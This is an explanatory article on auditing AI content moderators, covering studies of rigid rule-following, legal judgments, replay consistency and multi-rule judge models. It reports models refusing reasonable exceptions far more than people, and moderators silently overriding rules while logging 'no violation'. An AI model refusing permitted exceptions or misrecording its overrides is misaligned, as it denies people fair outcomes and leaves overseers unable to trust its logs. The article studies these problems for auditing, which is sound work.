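| Stop at a red light | Someone has fainted up ahead and the road is otherwise empty | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with $150 or less a month | The family has $151 | 79.1% |
| Accept returns only in original condition | The shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
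| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The thirteen models came from OpenAI (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5), Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite) and Meta (Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout). They refused almost every exception, including many that most people granted. Ten problems, each in six versions, gave 60 comparisons with human answers. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

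People were also more lenient about smaller departures from the policy, as in the two pizza deliveries, but the models mostly refused whether the flour was one cent or fifteen dollars too expensive.

The models were not obviously wrong. The prompts stated a policy and included no permission to depart from it, and the professor in one problem had told the class there would be no exceptions. A new employee with the same instructions might also refuse the torn shirt, or might ask a manager, but the models could only answer yes or no. The human answers are also only a rough standard. The participants had no stake in the shirt company, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely than laypeople.

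The experiment therefore measures what models do without a discretion clause. If the hypothetical platform deleted its clause, a moderator similar to these models would probably override the slur rule very rarely, and the auditor could treat a sudden rise in overrides as a sign that something had changed. But all thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model released in late 2026 would do with the same problems.

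### Making a model more flexible

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways to make the models decide more like people. The simplest was to add a sentence telling the model to decide by consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties; or virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. This failed. GPT-4o still wouldn't pay $10.01 for the flour under any of the theories, and only its justification changed. Its reason was that the friend might be upset when the prompt mentioned consequences, the duty to follow the friend's instruction when it mentioned duty, and respect for the friend's wishes when it mentioned virtue. This should make an auditor cautious about the reason a moderator records for an override.

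They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They calculated the gap between the model's refusal rate and the human one in each of the 60 versions, then averaged the gaps. The average for GPT-4o-mini fell slightly, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, worked much better. The examples here were the participants' own answers. The researchers trained some copies only on "yes" or "no" and others on the answer followed by the person's explanation, such as that the customer wasn't to blame for the torn shirt. They then tested the copies trained on explanations again, on problems that weren't in their training data. The table gives the average gap from the human refusal rate, in percentage points.

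| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on yes or no | Trained on explanations | Trained on explanations, tested on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o needed only 50 explanations per problem to get this close. The study's abstract calls explanations critical, but they were critical only for GPT-4o. Gemini did slightly better without them when it had all 303 answers to learn from.

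A model could also get closer to people by refusing less often. To test this, the researchers shuffled the six versions of each problem, so that the one-cent flour might be paired with the $15 overrun, and compared the models' answers with the human answers again. The models' answers matched the human answers better in the real order than in the shuffled ones, so the models had learned something about which exceptions people make, beyond becoming more lenient.

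A platform could do the same with the past decisions of its best reviewers. If those reviewers made exceptions for posts by journalists more readily than for similar posts by everyone else, the model would probably learn that preference along with the sensible exceptions.

### When the model knows what a rule is for

None of this means that models can't see the purpose of a rule. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this directly with rules much like Schauer's restaurant ban on dogs. Their version tells the reader that the ban exists to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. Four people then come to the restaurant:

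- Joe brings an unruly dog, which violates both the text and the purpose.
- Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog, which violates only the text.
- Bill brings a naughty pet monkey, which violates only the purpose.
- Steve brings some colleagues, which violates neither.

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each person in the stories had broken the rule. Violating the rule's text raised the models' ratings by 2.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the model and the set of stories, and violating its purpose raised them by 1.7 to 3.2 points. The human participants also gave weight to both.

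The models could have memorised published answers to the older stories, so Nunes and colleagues wrote a new set after the models' training cutoff. The pattern held, although people relied on the text a little less in the new stories. Nobody had predicted this change, and the models shifted in the same direction. In a repeat, newer, cheaper models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3) again gave ratings that correlated closely with the human ones (median 0.91).

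Derek's guide dog and the post about the woman on the bus both break a rule without doing what the rule is meant to prevent. Models disagree most about such cases. In a further experiment with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus judged in at least 89 percent of cases that someone who violated only the text had broken the rule. Gemini did so in 70 percent of cases when told to reflect for 15 seconds and 54 percent when told it had 4 seconds to answer, although neither instruction changed how long it actually had. An irrelevant sentence in a moderation prompt could similarly change how often a model overrides a rule, and the platform would have no reason to suspect it.

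GPT-4o gave weight to a rule's purpose in this study but refused nearly every exception in the one about the torn shirt. This may be because Nunes and colleagues told the models what each rule was for, whereas the shirt company's policy came without an explanation. It may also be because Nunes and colleagues asked whether somebody broke the rule, while DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues asked what to do about it. Neither study shows which explanation is right, and there may be others.

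This difference affects what a moderator logs. If stating the purpose makes a model more flexible, the platform can get better overrides by adding the sentence about what the slur rule is for. But if the question has that effect, a moderator may decide that the post about the bus never broke the rule and log "no violation", which is a silent override under the convention used here. The recorded override rate could then be close to zero even though the moderator often departs from the text.

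### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

Judges face the same choice between following a rule and departing from it because of the result it gives. In one experiment, published in 2016, the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same question. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o.

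Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent did not. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as the law students in the original experiment had. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call the model a formalist, which in legal theory means someone who decides only by applying the rules.

Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment on a more technical question. A judge in Wyoming or South Dakota must decide which state's law applies to a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska. One of the two courts must use a firm rule and the other a looser standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the federal judges did so 52 percent of the time.

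A Washington Post article, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, described two ways to read these results, as evidence of the judges' "manifest fallibility" or of their "superior wisdom". On the first reading, the judges let irrelevant details sway them and got a technical question wrong about half the time. On the second, they noticed where the law would give a poor result and corrected for it. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but notes that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the standard grants.

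The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that the models' consistency may be a weakness. He said that law students are rigid in the same way and that few people would want them as judges. He also said that the human judges sometimes made plain factual or legal mistakes, so good judgment can't explain all of their departures.

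The 52 percent figure is consistent with both readings. With only two states to choose from, a judge who tossed a coin would be right about half the time. So would a judge who always chose the state with the fairer law, if each state was the correct answer equally often. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether the departures cluster in cases where the law gives a bad result.

The design of the war crimes experiment would suit a moderation audit. The post about the bus mentions that the mother is 71 and no longer goes out. These details make her sympathetic but have no bearing on whether her child is reporting abuse or joining in. The platform could write versions of the post with and without them, and versions that report the slur or endorse it. A good moderator's decision should depend on whether the post reports or endorses the slur, not on the details about the mother.

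### Law or justice, but not both

Under a discretion clause, a moderator must treat the rule as binding in most cases but recognize the few in which it should override the rule. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that models are bad at combining the two. Their six experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions.

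People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. Models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when prompted to consider sympathy for the people in the case or to predict what a judge would decide, but remained far more rigid than people.

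This experiment comes the closest of these to testing a discretion clause, and it suggests that such a clause could have an all-or-nothing effect. A moderator would remove nearly every matching post without the clause, but would stop treating the slur rule as a rule if it were allowed to do "whatever is fair". The word "plainly" in the hypothetical platform's clause is meant to prevent both outcomes, but Katz and Zamir's results give some reason to doubt that one adverb will be enough. The results also suggest that requiring the moderator to give written reasons won't change its decisions much, though the reasons may still be useful to whoever checks them.

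### The direction of a model's mistakes

The evidence so far mostly concerns how rigid models are compared with people. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compare models with a reference answer and record the direction of the models' errors. They collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and written evidence, and tested models on 128 of them. Each model receives the evidence, candidate statutes and earlier cases, and must produce the charge, the outcome and the sentence.

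Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for every case. The first gives the court's actual decision. The second applies the statute rigidly, whatever the circumstances. The third shows what Tu and colleagues call ungrounded discretion, which argues from the story of the case on legal grounds that the record doesn't support. A program then compares the kind of outcome and the length of the sentence to find which of the three is closest to the model's judgment.

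A model misses when its judgment lands closest to one of the two faulty ones. If *R* is the number of rigid misses and *U* the number of ungrounded ones, the direction of its misses is

direction = (*R* − *U*) / (*R* + *U*)

The score is +1 if every miss is rigid and −1 if every miss is ungrounded. This table lists commercial models above the line break and open-weight models, which anyone can download, below it.

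| Model | Closest to the court | Rigid misses | Ungrounded misses | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that open-weight models drift towards unsupported grounds and frontier models towards the statute's default outcome. That conclusion needs qualifying, because the commercial models made no more rigid misses than the open-weight ones, and mostly fewer. Their scores are positive because they made so few ungrounded misses that rigid ones were the larger share of a small total.

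A likely explanation is that the two kinds of miss happen at different stages. A weaker model fails to work out what happened and which law covers it, so it relies on the story. A stronger model works out both but sometimes fails at the last step, weighing the circumstances. Tu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but some of their other results support the first half of it. When they made Qwen reason in a fixed order from the statute to the facts to the conclusion, its ungrounded misses fell from 39 to 18, while its rigid ones rose from 19 to 23. With a method that searched the legal materials step by step, it made 2 ungrounded misses and 23 rigid ones. The model was the same size throughout, so size can't be the whole cause.

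The second half has less support. Tu and colleagues also built a system around Qwen, and one part of it supplies lessons about how courts have treated similar circumstances. Removing that part should have added mainly rigid misses, but rigid misses rose from 12 to 14 and ungrounded ones from 7 to 9.

GPT-5.6 missed only 8 of the 128 cases, or 6.25 percent. With so few misses, its direction score is fragile. If two of the seven rigid misses had been ungrounded instead, the score would have fallen from +0.75 to +0.25. The standard is also lenient, since a judgment only has to be closest to the court's, and GPT-5.6 matched the exact sentence in 85 percent of cases. The comparison covers outcomes and not reasoning, so a judgment can count as ungrounded because its sentence happens to be close to the ungrounded one. The scoring also assumes that the court was right.

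An auditor can use the same score for overrides by counting a wrongly removed post as a rigid miss and a wrongly left-up post as an ungrounded one. In the opening table, the moderator that overrides too little then scores +1, the one that overrides too much scores −1, and the one that overrides the wrong posts scores 0 despite 760 misses. The score is therefore useful only alongside the number of misses.

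### What developers tell their models about judgment

Developers also publish documents about how they want their models to treat instructions. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation and sometimes fail to serve their goal. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, and it favours them where mistakes would be severe or judgment is unreliable.

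Even with this preference, Claude could use a good deal of judgment about its own conduct and still apply a platform's rule to the letter. Under its constitution, Claude should also follow a business's restrictive instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. A flat ban on slurs easily meets that condition.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own instructions above those of the business using the model, and the business's above those of its users. It asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. That encourages a model to interpret rules by their purpose, which is Fuller's approach and a likely source of silent overrides. Under both documents, a platform that wants its moderator to make exceptions does better to say so in the prompt than to rely on the model's good sense. Both describe the developer's aims, and the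 experiments show that models' behaviour can differ noticeably from them.

### From shirts and statutes to slurs

These results apply only partly to moderation. One reason is that an exception in moderation can harm a third party. When a shop accepts a torn shirt, the customer benefits and only the shop loses money. But leaving up a slur harms the people it refers to, who aren't part of the conversation. People might well have been less generous with the shirt if another customer had been left without one.

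Many of the rules in the torn-shirt study also have a natural scale. Flour can cost one cent or fifteen dollars more than the limit, and a small overrun is an obvious candidate for leniency. A ban on listed slurs has no such scale, because a post either contains one or it doesn't. Posts do vary in how clearly removing them would defeat the rule's purpose, but a moderator has to judge that from a few lines by a stranger. The decision-maker in the legal experiments had a case file, and the story in the experiments by Nunes and colleagues stated the relevant facts outright.

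Models may also apply rules more strictly in legal cases than in moderation. Posner pointed out in his lecture that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, where judges present their decisions as the result of rules. Platforms' rules have no comparable body of published opinions. But a model may be stricter with slurs than with flour because its developer has trained it to avoid offensive language.

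These experiments probably differ most from real moderation in their mix of cases. Their scenarios mostly describe someone with a reasonable claim to an exception, whereas most posts that match a slur rule may be ordinary abuse. A moderator that is slightly too lenient with ordinary abuse can make many bad overrides, and an experiment made up of hard cases won't reveal this.

None of the studies described here gave a model a moderation policy, an explicit discretion clause and a set of posts to decide. A platform could run that test itself. Its reviewers could choose 400 posts that match the rule, 200 that clearly deserve an exception and 200 that clearly don't. The moderator would decide all 400 under three prompts, one without the clause, one with the current clause, and one with the clause plus a sentence stating the rule's purpose. If the clause works, overrides should rise sharply among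 the deserving posts and hardly at all among the others. If it only makes the moderator override more often, regardless of whether a post deserves an exception, overrides will rise in both groups.

Suppose that with the current clause the moderator leaves up 62 percent of the posts that deserve an exception (124 of 200) and 2 percent of the others (4 of 200). If 1,000 of the platform's 20,000 monthly matches deserve an exception, the moderator makes 620 good overrides. It also makes 380 bad ones, because the 2 percent rate applies to the other 19,000 matches. This is the moderator in the last row of the opening table. Only 62 percent of its overrides are right, which is enough to justify the clause if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but not if leaving up an attack is three times as bad as removing a post that deserves an exception.

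## Consistency when the same case is decided again

Reviewers can sort 400 posts into those that deserve an exception and those that don't, but nobody has sorted most of the 20,000 posts that match the slur rule each month. An auditor can still test whether the moderator would decide a post the same way twice without knowing the right decision. The basic method is a replay, in which the auditor gives the moderator a case it has already decided without showing it the first decision.

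### Which differences count

Consistency means treating like cases alike, but no two posts are identical, so an auditor first has to decide which differences matter. If a second post reports that a woman on a train shouted the same slur at somebody's father, nearly everyone would want the same decision as for the post about the bus. The right decision is less obvious if the second post's author has two million followers. People who think a slur does more harm when more people read it will accept a different decision, while others will call it arbitrary. Counting decisions can't settle this disagreement. Under the hypothetical platform's discretion clause, a difference should matter only if it affects whether removal would defeat the rule's purpose.

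Replaying an identical post avoids the problem. Other tests of consistency change something, so the auditor has to assume that the change shouldn't matter.

| Test | What the auditor changes | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rewording | The wording of the post or the question | The new wording means the same |
| Surrounding text | The other rules in the prompt | Those rules have no bearing on the post |
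| Another model | The moderator | Both models have the same policy and the same permission to override |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses psychologists' names for two of these: test-retest reliability for repeating the prompt and parallel-forms reliability for rewording it.

A model's answer may depend on how the question is worded. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) asked language models about a set of contract disputes. For each dispute, they asked in one session whether one party should prevail and in a separate session whether the other party should. The two answers were consistent about 85 percent of the time. An auditor could similarly ask a moderator whether a post should stay up and, in a separate request, whether it should come down.

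### Sixteen crimes and 208 judges

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. They separate three kinds:

- Level noise is a difference in average severity. One reviewer overrides the slur rule in 3 percent of matches and another in 8 percent.
- Pattern noise is a difference in which cases people treat severely. Two reviewers both override in 5 percent of matches, but one spares quotations in news reports and the other spares jokes among friends.
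- Occasion noise is variation within one person. A reviewer removes a post when tired and would have left it up after a good night's sleep.

A noise audit measures this variation by having several people decide the same cases independently. The auditor doesn't need to know the right decisions, because if a crime has only one right sentence, at least one of two different sentences must be wrong.

The best-known example is *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), which reported interviews with 264 US federal judges. It also analysed the sentences that 208 of them gave in 16 invented cases, half of them bank robberies and half frauds. Each judge read the same seven facts about a case, such as the offender's age and criminal record, and could impose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine.

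The average prison term was seven years. Kahneman told UBS that the sentences two randomly chosen judges gave for the same case differed by four years on average. According to UChicago News, all the judges agreed to impose a prison term in only three of the 16 cases.

Clancy and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in sentences came from the cases, from the judges' general severity, and from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, robbery may add more years with one judge than with another.

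| Decision | Case | Judge's general tendency | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The judge's general tendency corresponds to level noise, and much of the interaction is pattern noise. For prison terms, judges' different reactions to particular facts accounted for 22.8 of the 34 points, and their different views of robbery and fraud alone accounted for 11.7. Each judge had fairly stable views, but these differed from one judge to another.

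Judges in real cases know more than the seven facts given in the study, and the extra information might bring their sentences closer together. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the study could not separate occasion noise from other variation. Giving a person the same case twice is difficult because people remember what they decided.

Replaying cases to a language model is much easier than replaying them to a human moderator, since the model doesn't remember earlier requests unless somebody includes them in the prompt. A platform that uses one model for every post has no noise between reviewers, but it still has occasion noise.

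### Replaying 20,000 posts

Suppose the hypothetical platform replays all 20,000 rule matches from one month. The moderator again overrides the rule for 1,000 posts, but only 600 of them are among the original 1,000.

| | Second run: left up | Second run: removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: left up | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| First run: removed | 400 | 18,600 | 19,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

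Raw agreement is the share of posts with the same decision in both runs:

raw agreement = (600 + 18,600) / 20,000 = 96 percent

The high agreement between the two runs comes mostly from posts that the moderator removed both times. A faulty moderator that removed every post in the second run would still agree with the first run on 95 percent of posts, even though it would repeat none of the overrides.

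Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. If two runs each picked 5 percent of the posts at random, both would leave up 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of them and both would remove 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent. They would therefore agree on 90.5 percent of posts without any judgment at all. Kappa is the improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095 ≈ 0.58

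A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the moderator's agreement is a little over halfway between chance and perfect. The faulty moderator that removes everything has a kappa of 0.

Real moderation labels can also show high raw agreement but low kappa. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelled tweets for scams and adult content with raw agreement above 97 percent for both. The average kappa across languages was 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently.

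Kappa has its own drawback, which is that it depends on how common overrides are. Two platforms with different override rates can't easily compare their kappas. An auditor should therefore also report the simplest figure, the share of the first run's overrides that the second run did not repeat:

overrides not repeated = 400 / 1,000 = 40 percent

Users would probably care about this figure most. If the moderator had decided again, four in ten of the people whose posts stayed up would have lost them, and 400 people whose posts were removed would have kept them. The auditor has to replay the removals as well as the overrides to find those 400.

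The override rate is exactly 5 percent in both runs, so a monthly total would show no change. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports running each content-moderation system five times and calls the variation between runs negligible, because the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.0074. But accuracy can also stay the same when a system corrects some of its earlier mistakes and makes an equal number of new ones.

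The auditor also can't tell from two runs how many posts are close calls. The figures in the table would be expected if the moderator always left up 200 posts and had a 50 percent chance of leaving up each of another 1,600. They would also be expected if it had a 60 percent chance of leaving up each of about 1,667 posts and never left up any others. Ten runs would be enough to distinguish these possibilities, because about 200 posts would be left up in all ten runs in the first case and about 10 in the second. The auditor could run this longer test on a sample rather than on all 20,000 posts.

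### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable every possible next token is, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer.

In practice, an AI moderator may not reach the same verdict when it decides the same case again. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the number of other requests the server is processing. That slight difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and one changed token early in the model's reasoning can lead to a different verdict.

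*STALE* (2026) lists this batching of requests among the causes of variation, along with other server effects and differences in how providers run a model. *A validity-guided workflow* adds unannounced model updates to the list and concludes that retesting is necessary even at temperature zero. Some providers don't let customers choose the temperature.

Some systems are much more consistent than others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items, or 87 percent. Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each verdict, was steadier. Over five passes through one dataset, it changed its verdict at least once on about 3 percent of items, all of which had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

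If moderators behave like Jev, the overrides that don't repeat will mostly be borderline cases. The platform could then use replays to choose which posts to send to a person. On the hypothetical platform, that would mean sending 800 posts a month, far fewer than 20,000.

### One rule among fifty-seven

A moderator's prompt normally contains many rules, and the other rules can affect how a model applies the one about slurs. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* with six judge models, which are language models used to decide whether something breaks a rule. The six included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B.

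Liao and colleagues used 500 scenarios, in which a judge had to assess an AI assistant's response to a user, and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge first assessed each scenario with all 57 rules in the prompt, giving a verdict on every rule. It then assessed the scenario again in separate requests, each containing one rule and any others needed to interpret that rule. The researchers made every request five times to distinguish differences between the two settings from random variation.

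Depending on the model, judges decided between 64.9 and 78.9 percent of the rules significantly differently when they saw all the rules together than when they saw each rule alone. For nearly all of these rules, judges found fewer violations when the rules appeared together. In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old who won't sleep, and the assistant gives a dose and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule. When it saw all 57 rules, it noticed that a safety disclaimer was missing but found no violation.

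Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on the ruleset as a whole. Breaking one rule breaks the set, so the verdict on the set should match the most severe verdict on any single rule. They scored "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, and called a judge inconsistent on a scenario when

verdict on the whole ruleset ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

The share of inconsistent scenarios rose from roughly 10–30 percent with two rules to 40–80 percent with all 57.

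Some of that increase may come simply from making more requests. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2 percent of single-rule requests, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one false violation in 4 percent of scenarios after two requests and in 68 percent after 57. The comparison of individual rules avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the surrounding text affects the verdict. Neither comparison shows which verdict is right, because a judge may be too lenient when it is given all the rules or too strict when it is given only one.

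The judges' overall verdicts were almost perfectly consistent with the single-rule verdicts they gave in the same response. The judges could work out that one violation was enough, but the other rules had already changed what they counted as a violation.

A long policy can produce silent overrides this way. Given only the slur rule, a moderator might find that the post about the bus breaks it. If the prompt also says that users should be able to discuss abuse, the moderator might log "no violation". Its verdicts on all the rules would be consistent, so nothing in the log would look wrong. The moderator may have detected the violation and overridden the rule, or it may have missed the violation by mistake. For a list of banned words, the auditor can find such posts with a text search. For a vaguer rule, the auditor can rerun the moderator with only that rule and compare the verdicts.

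Reading rules together is often legitimate. Courts interpret a statute as a whole and try to make its provisions compatible. Many of the largest changes in the experiment involved rules of style, such as "Be concise and conversational". A long answer may seem to break that rule, but a reader who also sees "Be thorough but efficient" has a reason to accept it. On a platform, a written exception or a statement that one rule takes priority over another should affect the decision.

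A rule about copyright, however, shouldn't affect whether the moderator leaves up a slur. The auditor can remove unrelated rules like this from the prompt and run the same posts again. If the decisions change, a sensible reading of the rules together can't explain the change. The experiment gives some reason for concern, because all six judges also became more lenient about a rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given, which Liao and colleagues call safety-critical.

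Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** They required the judge to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict. Compared with other prompts, this made three models more consistent and two less so.
- **Training.** They trained Gemma so that its verdicts on the whole ruleset would match its own verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency in new scenarios fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. The training changed 36.4 percent of its overall verdicts but only 3.7 percent of its single-rule verdicts.
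- **Rewriting the rules.** They built a system in which one part looked for scenarios that the rules left ambiguous and another revised the rules. The two best revisions made 17.8 and 21.4 percent of new scenarios consistent, and made about 4 percent inconsistent.

Both revised rulesets stated priorities between rules and added exemptions. This remedy is closest to what a platform should want, because users and auditors can read the exceptions. But stating priorities alone doesn't reliably improve consistency. When Liao and colleagues added the Model Spec's ranking to the original rules, three models became more consistent and two became less consistent.

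The researchers trained the model to be consistent with the single-rule verdicts, but they could equally have chosen the overall ones. If a platform trained its moderator to match what it decides when it sees only the slur rule, the moderator might stop making exceptions that other parts of the policy justify.

### When two models read the same policy

Real moderation policies are much longer than 57 short rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. They gave several models Bluesky's policy and had them label 4,000 Bluesky posts.

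Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 agreed on most labels, such as "rude", "threat" or "safe". Their agreement was lowest, at 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, for posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful. Like kappa, Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but is less sensitive to how rare a label is.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models which parts of the policy supported their decisions, then ranked the rules by how often each model cited them. The correlation between the models' rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.82 for posts on which the models agreed and 0.58 for posts on which they disagreed. Models that reach the same decision tend to cite, and perhaps rely on, the same parts of the policy. The rankings are based on totals, so they don't show whether both models cited the same rule for the same post.

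When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. This is pattern noise between models, in the kind of choice that a discretion clause leaves open. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, but they agreed poorly with each other (kappa = 0.27). Both decisions may be defensible in many of these cases.

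An older experiment, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), found much larger differences. The researchers tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The average hate speech score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Google's Perspective API to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation system. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 to 0.94.

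These results don't necessarily conflict with the Bluesky study. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the systems no definition of hate speech, whereas Majumdar and colleagues supplied a detailed policy. The seven systems' scores also don't all measure exactly the same thing, so systems with different scores may still make the same decision. Still, a platform that changes its moderator can't assume the new model will make the same decisions, particularly if the platform's policy is vague.

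Models may nonetheless agree with one another more than people do. In their main experiment, Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause in each of three real contracts and asked 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models what it provided. The models mostly chose the same answers, and their answers varied less than people's did. They were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the lawyers. This result makes it plausible that replacing a team of reviewers with models would reduce noise, although filling a gap in a contract is a different task from deciding whether to follow a rule.

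### Reddit moderators as a human baseline

To judge whether a moderator's inconsistency is unusually bad, a platform needs to know how often people disagree about the same posts. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.27 million approvals and removals in 24 Reddit communities, which volunteers moderate with the help of simple bots. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54 percent of all actions.

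In 87 percent of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person last. Usually, the bot had removed a comment and the person restored it. One bot removed a comment whose author jokingly called themself a "europoor", because the word was on a racism filter. A moderator restored the comment, which was much like overriding a word list.

The figures for disagreement between people are harder to interpret. Fewer than 8 percent of disputed sequences began and ended with a human moderator, which would be roughly 1 percent of all moderation. But Alipour and colleagues report that 54 percent of the actions in disputed cases came from cases that involved no bot, which would be about 7 percent of all actions. Both figures can be right only if a few disputes among people involved many actions.

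Neither figure comes from a replay, because the second moderator could see what the first had done and chose to step in. Most posts never got a second review. When two moderators took opposite actions, the one who reversed the decision had on average 51 more days of moderating experience, so some disputes were probably corrections by senior colleagues. The communities had also volunteered to publish their logs, and many of these communities were political or controversial.

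The study is more useful for showing which cases are difficult. Llama 70B, the best of six models tested, scored 0.61 at predicting the final decision in cases that human moderators had handled without dispute. In cases disputed only among people, it scored 0.51, where chance is about 0.5. The models are now old, and the communities' decisions are a debatable standard, but models may well be least reliable on the cases that people also disagree about.

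A platform can get a better baseline by having two of its reviewers independently decide the same posts under the same discretion clause. A random sample of 500 rule matches would contain only about 25 of the moderator's overrides, so the sample should include extra overrides, and the auditor should correct for the oversampling when calculating kappa. The moderator's kappa of 0.58 would be respectable if the reviewers' kappa were 0.45, but poor if it were 0.8.

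### Repeating a mistake

A model can make the same decision every time it sees a case and still be wrong about many cases. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes sending 50 questions twice to each of five decision models. Four gave the same decision every time, and the fifth did so 96 percent of the time. But models of this kind were right on only about 73 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Fifty questions are also too few to show that a model always repeats its decisions, since one that changes nearly 6 percent of them would still have about a 5 percent chance of repeating all 50.

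The moderator whose discretion clause produced 620 good overrides and 380 bad ones could repeat all 1,000 in every replay. Its kappa would then be 1, but it would be wrong about the same 380 posts each time. A moderator that removed every match would also be perfectly consistent, even though it would wrongly remove the post about the bus.

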